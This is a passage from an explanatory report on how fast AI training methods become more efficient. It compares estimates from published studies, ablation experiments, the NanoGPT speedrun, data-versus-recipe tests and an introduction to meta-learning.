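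They credit several inventions but can't say how much each contributed. Batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a similar scale, had cut the compute needed to reach a different accuracy target 14-fold. Shrinking one older network to suit AlexNet's modest accuracy cut compute by a factor of 2.1. Moving from ShuffleNet to EfficientNet cut it by a factor of 1.8, and EfficientNet's designers gave much of the credit to an automated search for the architecture.

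The 44-fold gain depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the size of the weight updates shrink smoothly during training instead of in sudden drops, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. Dividing 44 by that factor would give a doubling time of roughly 19 to 25 months, close to that of Moore's law.

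They still think 44 is probably too low, because the count starts with a network that could already do the task. The largest reductions in compute may come earlier, when a new method first makes a task feasible. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo needed. Nobody can check this kind of reduction by retraining, because the old system would be too expensive to run.

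Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier, halved every 17 months. In translation from English to French, the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, which means efficiency doubled every six months. OpenAI repeated its project on the computer game Dota after two months with a fifth of the compute, but this mostly shows how much less compute one team needs on a second attempt.

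Hernandez and Brown suggest there may be an "algorithmic Moore's Law" for important optimisation problems. Their longest series covers programs that solve mixed-integer problems, such as planning deliveries with a whole number of trucks, rather than neural networks. On fixed hardware, these programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, or about 19 doublings. However, the man who designed the benchmark and did the analysis ran a company that sells such programs. People also tend to measure progress in areas where it has occurred. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cite a survey of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers that found about half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

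### Fitting a formula to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu studied the same image task by fitting a formula. They extended a collection of 124 published vision models and left out re-implementations, which can benefit from later software. In their formula, a network's accuracy rises with its effective data and with a score for effective compute:

score = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

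Compute is measured in multiples of what AlexNet used. A year of research adds 0.159 to the score, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of research therefore adds as much as about one and a half doublings, so about eight months of research matches one doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 months. Efficiency grows tenfold a year at the fast end of that interval and 1.4-fold at the slow end.

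A halving time of nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap to AlexNet's modest accuracy. Early networks could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods save less there, but early networks may not have been able to reach the best recent scores with any amount of compute. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy, counting only the network's first guess, halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84 percent and less than a month for 88 percent.

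But AlexNet's accuracy on this measure was about 63 percent, and the formula still gives more than seven months, not 16, for a target that low. The choice of target therefore explains little of the gap. Some of the gap may come from retraining with newer code, which probably gave Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet better starting weights than the original. Or the gap may be noise, because 16 months lies well within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

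Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss on three collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia, and started from a known scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is large when a model is too small, and the third when it has seen too little text. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as if they increased N and D by a constant percentage each year. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time T of effective compute follows from those of N and D:

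1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if effective weights doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8- to 6.4-fold across the interval). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula, and the ten best combined gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

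The best-known figure from this work, a total gain of 22,000-fold, is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues give it for the period from 2014 to 2023. With a doubling every eight months, a gain of that size takes 9.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues apply the figure to 2012 to 2023, but eleven years at this pace would give a gain of more than 90,000-fold. The data include no observed gain of even 10,000-fold, because nobody trained an old design with the enormous amount of compute needed to observe one.

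Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so added compute contributed more than better methods. The transformer alone produced a gain of about 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average pace.

The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If those with the largest budgets also had the best methods, the fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. A 2026 Epoch AI essay by a co-author of the 2024 paper credits this objection to Parker Whitfill and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". By Whitfill's argument, growth could be as much as nine times slower, which, taken literally, would mean a doubling time of more than six years. But Whitfill and two colleagues estimated in 2025 that growth was threefold a year, with an interval of 2- to 40-fold.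 With updated data, the interval for the 2024 result has also widened, to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

Both formulas assume that progress is exponential, so neither fit shows that it is. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they have too little data to test whether the pace was constant. Ho and colleagues tried a cutoff for each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the pace before and after it. Only the cutoff at the start of 2017 showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. Moore had better evidence of exponential growth, because he could see the straight line in the counts themselves.

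### Language models since 2023

Users care more about whether a model can write a program than about its loss on Wikipedia, but leading models master most benchmarks for such skills within a year or two. To get a longer series, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores:

score = σ(s × (C − H))

C is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5's is 2.65.

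They then assumed that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed only in compute, and they had three suitable families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly gain of:

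e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

This gives the estimate of about sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.6 months. The estimate is sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. If b rises at the same rate for both model families, Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a 4.4-fold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold gain. Using each family's own figures for both k and b, the estimates are 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, and their intervals together run from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the high Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

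Other calculations on the same data gave different estimates. Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better methods, which makes compute look more useful than it is. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. Comparing models of similar capability directly gave anything from 2- to 400-fold.

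*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also compares models directly. It is a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Among models from 2023 to 2025, it finds those that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. By this measure, the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, halving every two to three months. The slopes mentioned in forum comments on the post, for three capability levels, work out at 17- to 26-fold a year.

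Trends extrapolated from a few models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If algorithms became five times more efficient every month, they would improve by a factor of about 240 million (5¹²) in a year. A more likely explanation for the difference between the two models is that xAI used more compute than it needed.

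According to Epoch AI, the post's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the sixfold estimate, agreed in the comments that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Years covered | Fixed standard | Yearly gain | Halving time | Range of yearly gain |
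|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 16 months | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | loss on text | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | score on many benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 months | 1–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | an existing capability | 16–60× | 2–3 months | 2–200× |

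The later estimates in the table count more things as progress, which could explain some of the apparent speed-up. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same images, so their 44-fold gain can't come from better data. Erdil and Besiroglu accounted for the amount of data separately. The 2024 estimate for language models doesn't separate better text from better use of the text, since either lets a model reach a given loss with less compute.

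The last two estimates also include at least some of the gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason step by step after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain multiplies the yearly rate of improvement by about 3. A reasoning model may also use more compute on each answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

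Benchmark scores can rise faster than loss falls. A developer can choose training material that resembles the tests, which raises scores without improving the model's predictions of ordinary text by the same amount. Epoch AI's essay treats this as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to new tasks.

Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one, because a developer can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of Google's BERT with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it does little for a developer who wants to build the most capable model so far. MIRI's estimate is therefore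 a better guide to how soon others can match a leading model than to how fast the leader can improve on a fixed budget.

Progress may really have sped up as well. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models grew about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But that growth includes the effect of larger training runs. Their method also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 percent of tests on artificial data that had none.

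### The densing law

The claim closest in form to Moore's law is about the size of models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, defines a model's capability density as:

density = weights that a reference model would need for the same performance / actual weights

A model with 2 billion weights that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. According to the densing law, the highest density among open models doubles about every 3.3 months, so a model half the size can match today's best after about three months. Like Moore's count of components, density measures how much fits into a given space. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which is one reason prices for using AI have fallen.

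The group used five benchmarks. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), it fitted the trend to 29 open models that had not gone through post-training. The oldest dates from 2023, so the series covers less than two years and about seven doublings at most. The group notes that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference model.

The trend can't last as long as Moore's law has. Ten years of doubling every 3.3 months would raise density about 90 billion-fold, so a network with 11 weights would match one that now has a trillion. Rising density also doesn't always reduce training compute. Training compute is estimated at six FLOP per weight per word, so a model with half as many weights and four times as much training text takes twice as much compute to train.

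The most direct objection comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tests models on factual knowledge. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of the same size should have gained 1.3 points a month, but they gained 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

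The paper's explanation is that a network needs a certain number of weights to store a given number of facts, and better training can't compress the facts further. The paper acknowledges that capability per weight has risen quickly on reasoning benchmarks. The densing law may therefore describe progress on reasoning tests fairly well, but it doesn't apply to everything a language model can do.

### What the estimates can support

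Published estimates for language models range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their error ranges are included, according to an essay by Epoch AI. Epoch AI attributes this wide range to a lack of data, since developers often don't disclose how much compute they used and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Public figures on post-training compute are too scarce for anyone to work out a reliable trend for that stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a figure of threefold a year for post-training, but called it informal and gave no reasoning.

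Even so, the author thinks "several times a year" is a fair description, because different methods all give results consistent with rates that high. One comparison avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how scores on this test rose with compute in OpenAI's earlier models, efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

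The author's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The author warns that this guess might change from one day to the next. Even the low end of the interval exceeds the 1.49-fold yearly growth in the price-performance of AI chips, which supports the claim that training methods improve faster than chips. But the interval is far too wide for a forecast, because over three years a twofold yearly gain compounds to 8-fold and a fiftyfold gain to 125,000-fold.

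The author also asks whether a tenfold improvement each year is believable. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. At that rate, its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. The author suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few inventions that save more computing power as training runs get larger.

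## Do algorithms still improve when computing power and data are held fixed?

Algorithms still improve when computing power and data are held fixed, but more slowly than most estimates for language models suggest. On small models trained on a fixed collection of text, training methods have become about 1.6 times as efficient each year since 2019, doubling about every 18 months. The two suspected causes of faster progress in large models are better training text and inventions that save more compute at larger scales. Experiments give some support to both, but researchers still disagree about how much each contributed, and nobody has published a controlled comparison at the scale of the leading models.

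### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for language models. They used ablation: they changed one part of a modern network back to its older form, retrained it, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Their test network was a transformer with 3.6 million weights. They compared all versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. This is a very modest standard, roughly that of giving the right word a probability of half a percent.

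| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The 2017 transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied within each layer | GeLU, an earlier function | 1.17× |
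| Newer schedules for shrinking the steps | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

The separate gains don't multiply. If they did, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, including the gain from the switch itself. It was only 7.9 times as efficient. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made since 2017 at once, the network became 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time can therefore make each seem more valuable than it was.

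These figures are rough. The 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 5.9 and 2.7. Either way, the total is small. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they couldn't easily test: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better text, and 1.6× for better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into words and pieces of words. This raised the total to about 76-fold, but 22,000 is still about 290 times larger.

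### Why the transformer's lead grows with compute

The missing gains could come from inventions that save little computing power in small training runs but a lot in large ones. To look for such inventions, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and stores information about earlier words in a fixed-size memory, but unlike a transformer, it can't go back to the words themselves. The researchers trained both designs on the same web text and tuned the step size separately for each.

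After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, they fitted a scaling law to each design:

LSTM: L = 39.7 · C^(-0.067)

Modern transformer: L = 86.2 · C^(-0.093)

The transformer has a larger exponent, so its error falls faster as compute grows. To cut the remaining error from 3.4 to 2.5, an LSTM needs about 98 times as much compute ((3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067)). A transformer needs only 27 times as much, so its compute advantage over the LSTM should grow about 3.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues report a similar increase, from 7.9-fold at a remaining error of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5.

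The same reasoning works for any two methods. Suppose the old one follows L = k1 · C^(-a) and the new one follows L = k2 · C^(-b). The new method matches the old one's error with a smaller amount of compute, C′, for which:

k2 · C′^(-b) = k1 · C^(-a)

Solving for C′ gives (k2/k1)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (k1/k2)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as both scaling laws hold. For the LSTM and the transformer, 1 − a/b is 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

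Most inventions since 2017 don't behave this way. An early transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the exponent either.

A researcher who tests a new method only at small scale could also miss gains that depend on scale, and reject the method as a result. For example, the fitted formulas predict that the LSTM and the transformer would perform equally well at about 10¹³ FLOP and that the LSTM would do better below that, although the formulas are not reliable for such small runs.

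### How to divide a compute budget

The second scale-dependent gain came from a better way to size models. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per word, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to add weights. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and text should grow in about equal proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team used and to some weights it hadn't counted.

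Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake without training new models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss was correct and worked out how much worse a model would be if its developer had followed Kaplan's advice. Applying their equations to two budgets gives these results, with text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Training compute | Kaplan's advice | Chinchilla's rule | Gain from switching |
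|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.27 billion weights, 6 billion tokens | 0.23 billion weights, 7 billion tokens | none |
| 10²² FLOP | 41 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion weights, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules nearly agree, so an experiment of that size would hardly reveal the mistake. At 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule produces a model eight times too large, trained on an eighth of the text it should have been. The calculation probably doesn't match history exactly, because nobody knows which rule the developers of many older models followed.

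### From LSTMs to the models of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's advice accounts for a 352-fold gain, and Chinchilla's rule for another 3.7-fold. The remaining changes, including mixture-of-experts models, contribute another 2.6-fold. The combined gain is 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The transformer supplied 8.5 of these doublings and Chinchilla's rule 1.9, so the two changes account for 88 percent of the logarithmic gain.

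This is still 6.5 times less than 22,000. Better text, better tokenisers, many small untested inventions and errors in the fitted exponents could all have contributed to the difference.

Progress over the same eleven years looks very different at other scales. The lead author, Gundlach, interpolated the middle row below in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026).

| Training compute | Gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year | Doubling time |
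|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20× | 1.3× | 31 months |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 1.6× | 18 months |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360× | 2.1× | 11 months |

Doubling every two years would have produced a 45-fold gain, so algorithms improved more slowly than Moore's law for people training very small models. Developers with the largest budgets gained far more from the same inventions.

### Growth of 63 percent a year, or none

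When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method that researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer design with more compute each year. They assume compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models.

This developer's algorithms seem to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM. They show no improvement when compared with a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every word, because they are always twice as efficient as that transformer. After three years without any new inventions, the comparison with the LSTM would still show a 4.3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

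The 63 percent figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues. The rounded exponents give 48 percent if the LSTM's compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's compute grows at that rate instead, the gain is proportional to C^(b/a − 1), and the result is 73 percent.

Researchers who use a model's publication date as a proxy for the quality of its methods can therefore mistake the use of an old invention at a larger scale for a steady flow of new ones. Moore's law doesn't have this problem, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on which older chip it is compared with.

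Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress might slow substantially if developers could no longer get more compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are more hopeful. They found that some inventions, including rotary encoding, help even very small models, and they argue that further discoveries of this kind could keep AI improving under limits on hardware. The two groups' measurements are fairly close, though. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold gain from rotary encoding, against 1.44-fold in the later ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, and both groups found a much larger gain from the transformer.

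### How far the curves reach

The experiments are better evidence for scale-dependent gains than for the total of 3,360, because the runs were small. The transformers were trained on 40 tokens per weight, so at six FLOP per weight per token, the largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The models of 2023 used about 65,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs.

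Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly. Changing the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves the total to between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves still match the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. In every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, however, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

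The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but published very little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for gradient descent, which researchers long considered much worse than newer optimisers for training transformers. But the experiments could also understate the transformer's lead, because all the networks processed passages of only 128 tokens, and a transformer's ability to look back at earlier words should help more in longer passages.

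The choice of text matters too. Using different text and a different tokeniser, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers, compared with Gundlach and colleagues' 0.093. That difference is larger than the one between the transformer and LSTM exponents in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Their comparison is fair because they trained both models on the same text, but the size of the gap could change with other text.

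The study also stops in 2023. It leaves out methods in later open models such as DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the transformer's record of earlier words and learns to predict several tokens at once. It does not cover reasoning models either.

### A race to train the same small model

The NanoGPT speedrun measures progress at a fixed scale without extrapolation. In this public contest, volunteers train a language model of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They all use eight H100 GPUs and text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The record goes to the training program that reaches a loss of 3.28 fastest.

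METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Taken by itself, that means training speed doubled every four and a half months.

But the contest began with old methods. The starting point was a 2024 reproduction by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of GPT-2, a design from 2019, and contestants first added techniques that others had published in the meantime. METR attributes 6.7× of the speedup to techniques that they imported directly, 3.0× to ones they adapted, and only 1.6× to ones they invented. The 31-fold gain therefore represents about seven years of research, from 2019 to 2026:

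31^(1/7) = 1.63

Gundlach estimated the FLOP that each speedrun record used and calculated progress of 1.61-fold a year. Faster software and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest, because Karpathy's program already used GPUs efficiently.

The timing of the records fits this explanation. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had cut the training time to three minutes by January 2025 and that it stayed near that level until July. They then cut it by another 20 percent in three months, partly with techniques that nobody had published elsewhere. Training became 15 times as fast in the first eight months. Over the next fourteen, once the contestants had caught up with published research, it became only about 2.1 times as fast, a rate of about 1.9-fold a year.

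Starting in 2024 also leaves out some earlier progress. Karpathy reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 for $672, while the original cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and about 3 to using fewer FLOP, because the training text was better and repeated less. Better use of the chips would explain the remaining factor of a little over 2. The estimates of price and of the amount of text could each be wrong by a factor of four, so better use of the chips may have contributed nothing. Parker Whitfill, whom METR cites, separately estimates a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since 2019, including gains from lower precision and faster software.

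At least one of the contestants' techniques has helped much larger models, but it isn't clear how many others would. Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update across a whole matrix of weights, came from the third record, and developers later used it to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach also found that the gains from the speedrun's methods were only slightly smaller in a model with 1.5 billion weights than in small models. But the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks not to work at larger scales. A contestant can win by tuning the settings for one particular model, without finding anything useful to others.

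The speedrun and the ablations also give different estimates of progress for the years they both cover. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply that efficiency rose 2.85-fold between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold rise. Gundlach suspects that tricks specific to the contest explain part of the difference, and that the experiments missed some real inventions.

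The contest fixes the hardware and the text but not the amount of human effort. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. At that price, doubling the speed again would cost about $175,000. The figure is based on interviews with two of the most active contributors and an AI model's estimate of the work behind each record, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. The 82 records set by July 2026 had increased the speed only 33-fold in total.

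### Better models or better text?

The speedrun and the ablations keep the text fixed, so they can't show how much developers gained by choosing better text. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better text accounted for most algorithmic progress, but admitted basing this on experience rather than detailed evidence. One example was Qwen3, a Chinese model with almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better performance. Beren attributed nearly all the difference to Qwen3's larger and better-chosen training text, and suggested testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new text.

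Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a test of this kind for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was much larger, and its makers had trained a program to pick pages that improve models.

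Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, adjusting the size of each model to suit its compute budget. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, which is lower for text that is easier to predict. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or collection needed to match the older one.

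| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (range of one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Text | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

By this measure, better text saved about three times as much compute as better recipes. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44, but the measured gain from changing both was only about 15. Patel and Han still describe them as mostly independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each collection explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. That calculation used only one training run per combination, at a single budget.

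Because the two gains overlap, it is hard to say how much of the combined gain came from the new text. Suppose that both separate gains are measured from the methods and text of 2019. If a developer changed the text first, the text would bring a gain of 12× and the new recipe only about 1.25×. If the developer changed the recipe first, the recipe would bring 3.7× and the text about 4×. The text contributes more in either order, but in the second case the two are almost equal. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations had the same difficulty, with separate gains that multiplied to nearly three times the combined gain.

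Results may also differ in large models. A small model can store little, so it benefits from carefully selected text. Patel and Han suggest that a large model might do better with more text of lower quality, since strict selection would leave so little that the model would have to train on it dozens of times. Recipes may also matter more in large models, because some newer techniques keep long training runs from breaking down but save little in a short run that would have worked anyway.

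The choice of benchmarks probably also affected the result. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based collection. The benchmarks mainly test ordinary English, so the Pile's variety did little to raise scores. The collections might have ranked differently on a programming test.

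Gundlach had studied the role of text earlier in 2026, using the reproductions of GPT-2. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 with fewer than 30 billion tokens and the smallest with fewer than 10 billion. The originals were each trained on about 100 billion. These reductions, of 3- to 4-fold and about 10-fold, seem to support Beren's view.

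Gundlach disagrees because OpenAI reached 100 billion tokens by going through a much smaller collection about ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of text. OpenAI could therefore have saved much of the compute by collecting more pages of the same quality and using them better. Gundlach puts the gain from quality alone at 2- to 4-fold and concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it". The argument depends on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, but progress in data is hard to separate from progress in algorithms. Chinchilla's rule, for example, changes only how much text a model reads, so researchers could count it as either.

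Gundlach is more sympathetic to Beren's view on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho avoids the classification problem by counting better algorithms and better data together as software progress. Ho considers the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

Evidence from larger training runs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most of the older collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although the makers of the newest claimed a tenfold gain. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a single archive of web pages. Developers can't keep improving their selection from one archive forever, so they will eventually need new sources or text written by AI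 models, neither of which the experiment covered.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives losses that the company measured for its largest models on text kept out of training. On OpenAI's current main test set, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and newer models have gone below 0.8. The models were all tested on the same text, but they were trained with different amounts of compute and on different text, so these losses don't show how much of the improvement came from algorithms. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the especially fast fall in loss in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

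## Do methods that learn how to learn improve exponentially?

The main experiments on methods that learn how to learn don't show exponential improvement. Each project has used its own tasks, budget and comparison methods, so nobody can combine the results into one series and calculate a doubling time. Some of these methods work, and one improved as its developers gave it more to learn from. But a learned optimiser from early 2026 performs only about as well as the human-designed Muon, and the winner of a large controlled competition between optimisers cut training time by 28 percent.

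### Two nested loops

Meta-learning puts one loop inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training, in which an update rule U turns the gradient into a change in the network's weights. In meta-learning, U has adjustable parameters of its own, p. If w_t stands for the weights after t steps and g_t for their gradient, each inner step is:

w_(t+1) = w_t − U(g_t; p)

The outer loop changes p so that networks trained with U end up with a lower loss L across many tasks. It looks for the p that minimises the loss after N inner steps:

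J(p) = average over tasks of L(w_N)

We can work through one outer step by hand with a very simple rule. Let U be p × g, which is gradient descent with step size p. The task is to minimise w², whose gradient is 2w, in two steps from w = 1. With p = 0.1, w falls to 0.8 and then to 0.64, so the final loss is 0.64², or 0.41. The outer loop repeats the run with slightly different values of p. The final loss is 0.33 with p = 0.12 and 0.50 with p = 0.08, so it falls at a rate of about 4.1 per unit increase in p. If the outer loop has a step size of 0.01, it raises p by 0.041 to 0.141, and the next run ends with a loss of 0.27.

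That single change to p took two complete training runs, which is why meta-learning takes so much computation. Useful rules have many parameters, and the outer loop may take 100,000 steps, each covering several tasks.

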